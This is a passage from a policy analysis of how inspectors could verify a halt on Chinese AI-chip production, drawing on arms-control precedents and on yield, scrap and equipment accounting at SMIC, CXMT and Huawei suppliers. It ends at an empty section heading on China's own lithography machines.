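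Masks offer a second check, because a fab cannot make Ascend chips without the Ascend mask set. Inspectors could seal those masks in a cabinet and record each time the fab took them out. SMIC could order a duplicate set, but it would have to use the duplicates in scanners whose logs inspectors read.

Inspectors would also have to decide where a fab ends. Patel and colleagues reported that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, connects two of SMIC's fabs. One made advanced chips and was under American trade restrictions, while the other could import more equipment because it officially ran only older processes. They regard the two as effectively one fab because wafers can move between them without leaving the clean space. They had no direct evidence of which wafers crossed the bridge, but a verifier would have to assume that any wafer could cross.

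If China declared only the advanced building, SMIC could send half-finished Ascend wafers across the bridge, complete them next door and ship them through an unmonitored exit. The agreement should therefore define a plant by its physical connections, regardless of the companies' legal boundaries. If China wanted to keep the second building out of the inspection area, it could close and seal the bridge. A camera that counted carriers in each direction would be weaker, because a returning carrier might hold different wafers.

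The same question arises for neighbouring sites with no bridge between them. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin High-Tech, which was free to import most Western tools, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. They say both companies belong to a network that Huawei controls. Tools can also go to a warehouse first and into any fab later. Inspectors would need to tag important machines wherever they are, and find out why any tagged machine had moved.

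### Managed access

Chinese officials could reasonably worry that foreign inspectors would learn how SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV machines. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off: a state fears that the openness needed to prove compliance will make it less secure. The usual answer in arms control is managed access, which lets the inspected site hide anything irrelevant to the check as long as it shows in some other way that it is following the rules.

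The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site's staff remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. They may also limit the visit to rooms the inspectors choose at random. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which extended the agency's inspection rights, permits similar limits to protect commercial secrets. Baker observes that inspectors verify nuclear agreements while seeing little of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers. He considers it unclear whether AI verification could protect secrets equally well.

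A fab seems fairly well suited to managed access, because inspectors don't need its most valuable secrets, the recipes that include the gases, temperatures and times for each step. They need to know how many wafers of each product leave the fab. Software that both sides had examined could calculate these totals from the machine logs without revealing the recipes. Staff could cover control screens, and inspectors could attach their own tags to machines instead of reading the makers' serial numbers. The tags would let inspectors track a scanner without China having to name a supplier that had broken export controls.

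Yield is harder to keep confidential. If inspectors watched the plant crush all its rejects in sealed boxes, they could skip counting the rejects, but they would still learn roughly how many there were. The agreement might limit this knowledge to a few officials, or allow publication only of combined figures for several plants.

Covers could also hide extra machines in a declared fab, which Baker lists as one way to cheat. Inspectors should therefore be able to walk through the whole building and count the large shapes under the covers. A lithography scanner is bigger than a van, so inspectors could count the scanners without seeing any of their parts.

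### Exit monitoring at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that inspectors can check a sensitive factory almost entirely from outside. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so the plant might have shipped SS-20s disguised as SS-25s.

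From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and monitored its gate day and night. They measured departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, and they could patrol the outer fence. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty also allowed weighing and some X-rays but kept the inspectors out of the site itself. Eight times a year, the Americans could ask the plant to open a missile's launch canister and let them look inside. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for a banned American missile.

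The arrangement survived a serious dispute. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped missiles from the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two governments disagreed about how the new scanner should operate. They settled the matter within weeks. The INF monitoring lasted its full 13 years, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under a later treaty, START I.

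At Votkinsk, as at SMIC, a single plant could make both a permitted product and a forbidden one that looked similar. Inspectors told them apart at the exit and did not monitor the production process. The Soviet Union also had an inspection team in Utah, which probably made it easier for the Soviets to accept American inspectors at Votkinsk. China might want a similar team at an Nvidia supplier.

But missiles are much easier to count than chips. Votkinsk sent out perhaps dozens of large missiles a year, and the inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's suppliers finish about 4,000 Ascend chips a day. A worker could carry several in a coat pocket. Exit monitoring would therefore work best for bulky items such as wafer carriers and server cabinets. For loose dies and packages, it would also need the seals, searches and sample tests.

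### What Iran's missing recordings cost

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is a closer match for chip production, because inspectors monitored the making of small parts as well as the finished machines. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which contain fast-spinning tubes called rotors. Some designs also use bellows, which are flexible joints between sections of the rotor. Iran declared its stock of rotors and bellows, along with the machines that made them. Baker describes continuous monitoring of the production areas, using methods that included cameras, seals, item counts and numbering. The aim was to stop Iran from building up centrifuges for a secret plant. Monitoring of rotors and bellows was to last 20 years.

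The additional monitoring under the Iran nuclear deal lasted about five years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the monitoring on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings and would not show them to the agency. In June 2021, an attack on a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj destroyed one camera and damaged another. Iran removed all four cameras from the site, and the recording from the destroyed one was missing. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, it removed the remaining cameras installed under the deal.

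The IAEA could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants under its ordinary safeguards and count the centrifuges installed there, but it could not tell how many rotors and bellows Iran had made in the meantime or where the spares were. The agency later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stock of centrifuges and these parts, and that this knowledge could not be restored. Even if Iran had let the inspectors back in, they would have had to start again from a new declaration, with no independent record of the missing period.

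A gap in chip monitoring would do the same damage much faster. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei's suppliers finish a significant quantity of chips about every 32 hours. After a longer gap, inspectors could recount the chips in declared data centres, but they would not know how many had gone elsewhere. They might be able to reconstruct some of the missing output from fab logs and sales records, as inspectors did from enrichment records in South Africa, but they would be relying on figures China had recorded without monitoring.

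The agreement could reduce this risk by having each camera send an encrypted copy of its recordings to a site outside China every day. Iran was able to withhold more than a year of evidence because it held the only copies. China might object to sending images of its plants abroad, but cameras aimed at exits and sealed stores would show little of the production process. Copies abroad would preserve only what the cameras had already recorded, so the plants should also stop shipping dies and chips whenever the monitoring fails.

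## Checking declared output against wafers, yield and memory

Inspectors can use their own counts to test whether the figures in China's declaration fit together. The basic tool is the material balance, which nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. Opening stock plus production, minus shipments and scrap, gives the stock a plant should have at the end of a period. Inspectors compare that with the stock they find:

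*U* = (*S* + *P* − *T* − *R*) − *F*

Here *S* is the opening stock, *P* is what the plant made or received, *T* is what it shipped, *R* is scrap and *F* is the stock found. *U* is the unexplained difference, which nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

In an illustrative month, a packaging plant starts with 50,000 Ascend 950 dies and receives 200,000 more. It ships 160,000 dies in 80,000 finished chips and crushes 40,000 that were in failed packages. It should have 50,000 dies left. If inspectors find 49,400, the unexplained difference is 600 dies, enough for 300 chips.

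According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, the difference should be zero wherever a plant handles countable items, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that process material in bulk, such as plutonium, always have some difference because no measurement is exact. Wafers and dies are easier to account for because they can be counted, so the packaging plant would have to explain its missing 600.

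But a plant can also cheat while keeping the difference at zero. If it records 600 good dies as scrap, *R* rises by 600 and the books balance. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners". They include discards, transfers to waste and corrections, and if nobody verifies them, an operator can use them to set the difference to any value.

Nuclear accounting is also least precise for scrap and waste. The glossary lists an expected uncertainty of 0.2% in the material balance of an enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, but 4% in a scrap store and 25% in a waste store. This imprecision matters less at an enrichment plant, where little of the valuable product ends up as scrap, than it would at SMIC, where more than half the dies on an Ascend wafer may be scrap.

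### From wafers to working dies

To judge whether the declared scrap is plausible, inspectors need to know how many dies a wafer holds and what share of them should work. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

*n* = π × *w*² ÷ (4 × *A*) − π × *w* ÷ √(2 × *A*)

The first term divides the area of a wafer of diameter *w* by the area *A* of one die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size of the Ascend 950's, or about 80 of the older 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. The true number depends on the shape of the die and the width of the saw cuts, but inspectors can determine it by looking at one wafer.

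They cannot settle the yield that way. The simplest yield model, the Poisson model, is *Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the density of fatal defects. It assumes that defects fall independently of one another. Leachman (2014), in the university course notes *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, finds it accurate for dies of up to about 25 square millimetres, or where the average die has less than one defect. On larger dies it tends to underestimate yield, because real defects cluster, so several can land on the same die and leave others intact.

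The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter, α:

*Y* = (1 + *A* × *D* ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering. With an α of 10 or more, the results are close to the Poisson model's. Leachman considers the negative binomial the most flexible model for large dies, but an engineer needs defect data from the plant to choose α. Without such data, engineers often use a model by B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs, which is close to the negative binomial with an α of 5. The Seeds model, equivalent to an α of 1, assumes the strongest clustering of the four models in this table.

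| Model | 950 die, 0.2 defects per cm² | 950 die, 0.3 defects per cm² | 910C die, 0.2 defects per cm² | 910C die, 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 45% | 30% | 26% | 14% |
| Negative binomial, α = 10 | 46% | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| Murphy | 47% | 34% | 31% | 19% |
| Seeds | 56% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

The choice of yield model alone can change the predicted yield of a 950 die by 11 to 15 percentage points. Relying on the Poisson model would also favour the plant, because if defects at SMIC cluster strongly, the real yield could be well above the prediction, and a declaration that understated the yield would look normal to an inspector.

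Inspectors might estimate the defect density from the yield of phone processors made on the same lines. If 70% of the phone dies worked, as in Epoch AI's illustration, the Poisson model would predict a yield of 35% for the 950 die, Murphy's model 38% and the Seeds model 44%. The comparison could flag a declared yield of 15% as too low, but not one of 33%.

Published defect densities do not help much either. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 0.09 defects per square centimetre and a clustering parameter (α) of 10 as example values for 7-nanometre technology. With those values, 70% of 950 dies and 56% of 910C dies would work, but the Institute for Progress cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascends. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) more realistically treats defect density and clustering as ranges. It combines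 dies per wafer with the negative binomial model to calculate how many working chips a budget will buy at a chosen level of confidence. Inspectors could set an expected range for each plant in the same way and investigate results outside it.

### What five percentage points can hide

Suppose SMIC processes 10,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies. The wafers hold 1.43 million dies, and at 0.2 defects per square centimetre about 45% of them work. If SMIC reports a yield of 40%, it hides about 72,000 good dies, enough for 36,000 two-die chips, or roughly 18,000 H100-equivalents. Even if one package in five fails, the hidden chips amount to about 14,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the suggested significant quantity of 3,200.

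Understating the 910C's yield by the same five percentage points would hide fewer dies than for the 950 but almost as much computing power. Ten thousand wafers hold 800,000 of the larger 910C dies, so the plant could hide 40,000 dies, enough for 20,000 chips worth about 16,000 H100-equivalents. This would be easier to notice, because at the same defect density only about 26% of 910C dies work, and the plant would be hiding nearly a fifth of its good dies, compared with a ninth for the 950. Huawei's switch to smaller dies therefore makes misreporting a little harder to notice.

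For 10,000 wafers, a significant quantity corresponds to about one percentage point of yield. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take roughly 53,000 wafers at a yield of 35%. To rule out the loss of one significant quantity over that full year, inspectors would have to know the yield to within 0.2 percentage points.

Baker proposes three ways to catch a fab that under-reports its production. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines or their power supplies, track the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor its gates. The first two would reveal undeclared wafers but not a false yield, since the fab uses the same machines and materials however many dies work. Gate monitoring would help only if the guards found the dies.

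### Why the yield is so uncertain

SMIC treats its yield as a commercial secret, and other companies' yields are a poor guide to it. Leachman and a colleague surveyed five chipmakers' plants in 2002 and 2003. Two of the companies ran 180-nanometre processes, but one had 12 times the other's density of random defects. A high yield at TSMC on 7 nanometres would therefore be weak evidence of SMIC's yield, and SMIC has the added constraint of export controls.

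Yield also improves as engineers learn. In Leachman's survey, the share of dies lost fell by an average of 4% to 6.5% a month, depending on the generation, and by 12% at the best plant. These were much older processes, and Leachman adjusted the figures to a die an eighth the size of the 950's, so they give only a rough idea of SMIC's likely pace. But if SMIC started with a yield of 35% and cut the share of dies lost by 4% a month, its yield would reach 49% after six months. A plant that kept reporting 35% would then be understating its yield by 14 percentage points, without having changed anything on its production line. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC has its best engineers working on yield, and that their own assumptions about how fast it will improve are deliberately cautious.

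Another difficulty is deciding which dies count as working. AI processors contain many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates an "effective yield" that includes such dies. The effect on the Ascend 950's yield depends on its layout. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 identical cores fill half of the die, and a defect in the other half is always fatal. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the dies are perfect. If Huawei also accepts dies with one faulty core, the yield rises to 63%.

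SMIC could truthfully declare the lower figure if the agreement counted only perfect dies as working. The remaining 18% of dies would go into the scrap account, although 95% of the cores on each still worked. The agreement should therefore count every die that can do useful work, weighted by its working cores. A secret project might also accept dies that a commercial customer would reject because they run slowly, use too much power or are likely to fail within a year.

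Manufacturers also lose dies at several stages. WikiChip calculates overall yield by multiplying four shares: wafers that survive the fab, dies that pass their test, packages that survive assembly, and chips that pass burn-in, a final run under stress. Suppose the true values are 98%, 45%, 80% and 98%. If the companies reported each one percentage point too low, they would conceal about 5.4% of all working chips. On Epoch AI's forecast for the 950, that is some 29,000 H100-equivalents a year, or nine significant quantities. None of the four figures would look suspicious alone, so inspectors should check the overall yield as well as each figure.

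An honest plant can seem to have the wrong yield if inspectors compare a month's output with the wafers started that month, because dies tested in May may come from wafers that entered the fab in January. If the number of wafers started grows by a third over the year, as Patel and colleagues expected of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, and the fab takes four months, dividing May's good dies by the dies on wafers started in May would make a true yield of 35% look like 32%. Inspectors can avoid this error by following each lot, a batch of usually 25 wafers that moves through the fab together, and calculating its yield only when the whole lot has been tested.

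### Test records

The test machine gives every die a code for "pass" or for a type of failure. Engineers plot these codes on a wafer map to show where the failures are, then stack maps from many wafers to find patterns. Leachman lists rings, bull's eyes, checkerboards and whole rows of failed dies. The most common pattern in the survey was a band of failures around the edge of the wafer, where the deposited films are uneven.

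A manager who relabelled good dies as failures would have to make the false failures fit the usual patterns of failure on a wafer. If they were scattered at random, they would look like extra defects, and inspectors could check for those defects in the fab's own inspection images. Fabs scan some wafers for defects during production, then lay the scans over the final maps of failed dies to see which kinds of defect cause failures. They also compare the losses they can explain with the total loss. Recording good dies as scrap would increase the unexplained loss.

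This check is limited because fabs scan only a sample of their wafers, and scans miss many failures that particles did not cause, so even an honest fab has a good deal of unexplained loss. If the government ordered it, SMIC's engineers could write software that produced convincing fake maps. They would find it harder to make those maps match scans from weeks earlier if the fab had deposited digital fingerprints of the scans on the day it made them. Inspectors could also use the small test circuits that fabs print in the strips between dies, because the circuits' electrical results tend to track yield.

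### Witnessed runs

Inspectors could measure the yield themselves by watching SMIC test some lots. They should choose the lots after processing but before testing, because a fab that knew the choice from the start could spoil those wafers to justify a low declared yield. They would also have to check the test program, since stricter pass limits would reject good dies.

The lots should come from different scanners and mask sets. Plants in Leachman's survey found that yields differed even between masks that all met their specifications, so a few lots from one machine might not be typical.

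A lot of 25 wafers holds nearly 3,600 Ascend 950 dies, which is a large sample, but yield varies from lot to lot. If it typically varied by five percentage points, inspectors who witnessed 100 lots in a year could estimate the average yield to within about half a point, with roughly two-thirds confidence. That would easily expose a declared yield that was false by five points, but not the loss of one significant quantity, which is 0.2 points of a year's yield. Inspectors would have to witness about 480 of the year's 2,100 lots to reduce the typical error to 0.2 points, and even then a loss of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

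### Sampled scrap

Retesting rejects is more efficient, because the evidence of a false yield is concentrated there. In the example of 10,000 wafers, the plant declares 858,000 rejects, of which about 72,000 actually work. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items to check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*k*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *k* is the number of false ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With β at 5%, inspectors would need to retest 36 dies. If the plant had hidden just one significant quantity (nearly 16,000 dies, after allowing for packaging failures), they would need to retest about 160.

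One working die in the scrap would not prove much, though, since genuine rejects sometimes pass a retest. If 2% of them normally did, inspectors would have to show that the rate was higher. Detecting the loss of a single significant quantity in 10,000 wafers would take about 900 retests. If the plant spread the same loss over a whole year's production, detecting it would take about 23,000 retests, or 64 a day. That still seems manageable, but it assumes that the normal rate stays at 2%. A drift to 2.3% would look the same as that loss.

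Inspectors can find good dies by retesting a sample of the rejects only if the dies are still there when the sample is drawn. A thief could remove them earlier and replace them with broken dies from elsewhere to preserve the count. The inspectors' cameras should therefore cover the rejects from the moment the test ends, and the plant should keep a record of each die's position on the wafer map until someone has retested or crushed the die.

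Sampling scrap is probably the best of the three methods for guarding against small losses. Witnessed runs are better at catching a plant whose test program is too strict, because retesting the scrap with the same program would fail the same dies.

### How errors add up over months

If inspectors estimate yields from samples, the unexplained difference will never be exactly zero, so they will have to decide when it is too large. Nuclear inspectors combine their measurement uncertainties into a single standard deviation, σ, for the whole balance. If measurement error is the only cause, the difference should fall within two σ of zero about 95% of the time and within three σ about 99.7%.

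The IAEA's glossary separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors go in both directions, so repeating a measurement partly cancels them. Repetition does not reduce systematic errors, because they always go the same way. For example, a chip tester with a slightly wrong pass limit would make a systematic error until someone recalibrated it.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's suppliers will finish 950s equivalent to about 45,000 H100s per month on average in 2026. The table shows how a 1% error in each month's count, or 450 H100-equivalents, would accumulate. The total error grows with the square root of the number of months if the monthly errors are random, and in direct proportion to the number of months if they are systematic.

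| Months | Accumulated random error (H100-equivalents) | Accumulated systematic error (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 5,400 |
| 36 | 2,700 | 16,200 |

A patient cheat could take about 270 H100-equivalents a month and have a significant quantity within a year. A monthly check would miss this because each theft would be smaller than one month's random error. Inspectors should also add up the monthly differences over longer periods, as the IAEA does. After 12 months, two σ of random error would be about 3,100 H100-equivalents, so a total loss of 3,200 would be just large enough to detect. Inspectors should also check whether the differences keep falling in the same direction. Random errors would produce gains in some months and losses in others, so a year of small losses would be suspicious even if each was within the monthly limit.

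Systematic error is the bigger problem, since after a year it would exceed the significant quantity by itself. The IAEA estimates such errors by measuring standards, which are samples with known contents. A chip inspectorate could keep a sealed set of good, bad and borderline reference dies and run them through the plant's testers every week. If the testers began to reject dies that used to pass, inspectors could correct the earlier figures.

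Inspectors cannot correct those figures by recounting the stock, because the plant has already crushed most of the dies. However, they could keep the rejects they sampled and test them again if they later doubted the machines. A year's sample of 23,000 dies would weigh about 17 kilograms.

### The memory balance

A hidden die is not much use without memory, so inspectors can draw up a second balance for high-bandwidth memory. It has the same form as the first, with stacks in place of dies. The 950DT has places for four stacks. If a cheat has hidden *G* good dies and *H* stacks, the number of 950DTs they can make is:

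*C* = *p* × min(*G* ÷ 2, *H* ÷ 4)

where *p* is the share of packages that work. The 72,000 dies in the example would need 144,000 stacks. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026, which would take about 1.2 million stacks if one package in five failed. The cheat would have to divert 12% of them, and CXMT's accounts would have to contain a second lie that matched SMIC's.

The memory balance is also currently more sensitive than the die balance. A significant quantity of 950DTs needs about 32,000 memory stacks, which is 2.6% of the Chinese supply, but only 0.6% of the good 950 dies. This advantage will shrink as CXMT and XMC expand.

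Memory makers could also hide output by understating their yields. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing stacks of eight dies than of 12. If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of eight-die stacks work. By reporting 97% per layer, CXMT could claim that only 78% work and hide about 8% of its good stacks. Inspectors would therefore need to retest rejected memory stacks as well as rejected processor dies.

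They would also need a separate balance for each type of memory. A surplus of old Korean memory stacks, for example, would suggest hidden 910C dies but provide little evidence about the 950DT.

Smuggled memory is a more serious gap, because it never appears in a Chinese plant's production records. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, the memory for a significant quantity of 96-gigabyte 950DTs would cost about $11 million. A government could easily afford several times that. Records from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would help inspectors trace only some of these purchases.

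The 950PR weakens the check further because it shares the 950DT's processor die but probably uses phone-type memory instead of HBM. A significant quantity of 950PRs would need roughly as much of this memory as 85,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones a year, so no memory balance could detect a loss that small.

Hidden 950PRs would be slower than 950DTs at tasks that constantly fetch data from memory, since their memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. But a secret project could still train on them less efficiently, and each counts for as many H100-equivalents as a 950DT. A memory balance can therefore limit the number of full-performance chips a cheater can build, but not the total number of chips.

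The gap may narrow. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans up to 2029 that later Ascends will go without fast memory, although a severe shortage could change that. It also thinks CXMT may have designed a special memory for the 950PR instead of supplying a standard type. If so, phones would not use it, and inspectors could count it as they would HBM. They could check which type it is by opening a few 950PRs before the agreement takes effect.

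## Searching for undeclared plants and hidden stocks

Accounting for every wafer, die and memory stack at SMIC, CXMT and the packaging firms would not reveal a plant that China had left out of its declaration. Such a plant would process its own wafers and ship its own chips, so the declared plants' records would still balance. To find it, inspectors need evidence from outside the declared system, such as a machine that a foreign company sold to China and that they cannot locate.

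China could also hide dies or finished chips without hiding a plant. A fab takes years to build and needs power, supplies and staff for as long as it runs, but dies can be stored in little more than a locked room. Most methods that might find a fab would therefore not find a hidden stock.

### What a hidden fab would need

A fab that makes Ascend-class dies needs lithography scanners and machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. This equipment stands in a cleanroom with filtered air and a floor that barely vibrates. A large fab draws on the order of 100 megawatts and uses tens of millions of litres of water a day, much of which must be extremely pure. It also needs regular deliveries of process gases and chemicals. Grunewald and Phenicie include skilled staff and practical know-how among the essential inputs. The finished dies then need memory and a packaging line.

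Those figures describe a commercial fab, but a secret one could be closer in size to a research line and still make enough chips to matter. Making a significant quantity of Ascend 950s (3,200 H100-equivalents) takes about 330 wafers if 35% of the dies work. A new plant working in isolation might get only 5% to work, and would then need about 2,300 wafers. That is roughly 190 a month for a year, compared with the 45,000 a month that SemiAnalysis projected for SMIC.

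A small undeclared plant could not reduce its equipment in the same proportion as its size and power use, because it would still need at least one machine for each type of step, even if that machine stood idle for most of the day. Equipment records are therefore better evidence of a small plant than its size or power use.

| Evidence | Large hidden fab | Small hidden line | Stored dies or chips |
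|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good during construction | Poor | None |
| Power and water data | Useful for checking a suspect site | Poor | None until the chips run |
| Foreign equipment records | Strong for now | Strong for now | None |
| Chemical suppliers' accounts | Useful | Poor | None |
| Recruitment records | Useful | Some value | None |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Good | Fair | Weak, but perhaps all there is |

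### Satellites, power and suppliers

Satellite images have already helped outsiders find Chinese fabs. In 2024 Patel and colleagues combined such images with ownership records to trace plants linked to Huawei. Besides the Pengjin and PXW sites, their images showed a new Shenzhen Pensun fab next to an SMIC plant. These were large new buildings, some beside well-known fabs, and nobody seems to have tried hard to hide them.

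Satellite images can show a fab's cooling equipment, gas tanks and electrical substation, but not whether the machines inside make 7-nanometre processors or simple chips for cars. China is building many ordinary fabs, so analysts would have a long list of candidates. A small production line inside an existing factory or research institute might not appear on the list.

Power data would be more useful for checking a suspected site than for starting a search. A 100-megawatt fab would be hard to pick out because it uses less than 0.01% of China's electricity, and many other factories use as much. But fabs run day and night, so a large, steady load at a supposed warehouse would need an explanation. Inspectors would need the site's meter readings, which Chinese utilities hold.

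Inspectors could look for undeclared plants by comparing foreign sellers' deliveries of photoresist with the number of exposures at declared fabs. Fabs coat each wafer with this light-sensitive chemical before every exposure, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that advanced scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James 2026). An undeclared plant as large as SMIC would stand out, but the small plant described above would use only about 0.4% as much resist as SMIC's advanced lines, which is probably less than those lines waste.

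### Recruitment, interviews and whistleblowers

Public evidence can accumulate slowly, as it did for the maker of China's new lithography scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of seven billion yuan. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

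On 27 July 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that an unidentified company in Shanghai was making the scanners. Reuters named Aishengna two days later, relying on an anonymous source. Corporate and recruitment records also showed that Aishengna shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up that reporters already knew. The company had been in the corporate register for almost three years before the public learned what it did. Intelligence agencies may have known much earlier.

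Recruitment records worked well as confirmation there, and inspectors could also use them to look for missing staff. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes China's pool of high-end lithography engineers as limited. If several of them left SMIC for an employer with no known fab, inspectors could ask their former colleagues where they had gone.

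Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a plant than a store, simply because more people know about a plant. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of making a credible report in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one person who knows the secret reports it in a given year, is 0.2%. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report within a year is about 86%, but if 20 people know, it is only 4%. If *q* is 0.01%, the chance with 1,000 people falls to about 10%. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, and it would depend heavily on how the state treated informants and their families. Interviews have the same weakness, since an engineer who expects an official to learn of the conversation will probably say little.

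### Counting imported lithography machines

Inspectors could search more systematically by accounting for equipment, and immersion scanners are the best machines to start with. These scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. SMIC depends on them because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a shorter wavelength. ASML makes at least 90% of immersion scanners, so a foreign list of them would have fewer gaps than a list of other machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers already sell well in etching and deposition.

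*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, by multiplying ASML's worldwide shipments of 129 machines by China's 70% share of sales. It puts the whole Chinese fleet at several hundred. ASML should have the serial number, model and delivery address of every machine it shipped, so it would not need to estimate.

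Inspectors could use those records to draw up a national balance:

*L* = *I* + *D* − *X* − *F*

Here *I* is the number of scanners that China has imported, *D* is the number it has made, *X* is the number scrapped or sent abroad, *F* is the number inspectors find, and *L* is the number missing. Inspectors have to tolerate some error when they estimate yield, but they should expect *L* to be zero, because scanners cost tens of millions of dollars each and are unlikely to be misplaced.

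Because *I* comes from companies outside China, inspectors can use this balance to test independently whether the declaration is complete.

The list has to include every machine, because even one missing scanner could support a large output of chips. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that a scanner could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. They say that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. A wafer may therefore need about 120 exposures. At half the maximum rate, one scanner could handle all the exposures for 10,000 wafers a year. With a yield of 35% and one package in five failing, those wafers would produce about 200,000 Ascend 950s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 30 significant quantities, if the plant had enough of everything else.

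### Where the machines are now

ASML's sales records would show which machines exist, but the machines may have moved since delivery. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 inquiry by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examined major toolmakers' sales by customer. It found substitute buyers that could still import American equipment after Washington restricted other Chinese companies. The inquiry also suggests that foreign toolmakers' records are detailed enough to start a national list of machines.

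American officials already have trouble tracking exported equipment. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a bipartisan letter about visits to check the equipment's location. The visits need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. Under a halt regime, inspectors would need much faster access, but they would arrive with a list of serial numbers. If a machine was not at its declared address, China would have to show where it was.

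The committee's report also describes how restricted production can appear at new sites. It cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics, a Chinese chipmaker, was preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai fab with equipment from unidentified suppliers. The fab was not on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted companies. A record of each scanner's location would show which machines Huali had and where they came from, regardless of the restrictions on the company.

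A combined account for all companies would be much more useful than a separate one for each. Patel and colleagues recommend treating Chinese fabs as interchangeable, since equipment can move between them after import. They describe a Huawei network that covers materials, equipment, optics, memory, advanced processors and chip design, and say that many of its companies were missing from the Entity List. They estimate that Huawei's network, SMIC and CXMT together bought more chipmaking equipment in 2024 than any company except TSMC.

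The list should also include every immersion scanner, even those with modest official capabilities. The House committee's 2026 report cites a December 2025 Financial Times article about Chinese fabs that upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from outside engineers. The upgraded machines could support 7-nanometre production, but a list restricted to the models that ASML sold as advanced would have omitted them.

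Chinese firms bought most of this fleet in a recent surge of purchases. CNAS reports that they spent $38 billion on equipment from the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from more than a third in 2024 to about 16% in the first half of 2026. But CNAS thinks continued servicing could keep a scanner running for up to 30 years, so the earlier purchases will matter throughout a long halt.

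### Servicing as a way to see the machines

Servicing would help inspectors keep the list up to date. ASML's immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute. ASML's engineers often do this work in China, so they could confirm each machine's location when they service it.

A hidden scanner would have to run without ASML's service visits. CNAS expects China's fleet of immersion scanners would deteriorate significantly within a year if ASML stopped servicing it. A secret plant might keep its scanners working longer, because it could use outside engineers and tolerate a slow machine. Inspectors should treat the loss of servicing as a serious handicap, but they can't assume the plant would have to close.

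American policy could soon end this source of information. The MATCH Act, a bill that a congressional committee approved in April 2026, would cut off sales and servicing to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute also favour ending maintenance, to reduce Chinese output. But Chinese firms would then have more reason to train their own engineers. A halt regime might do better to let ASML's engineers keep servicing machines, but only those on the list.

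### China's own lithography machines

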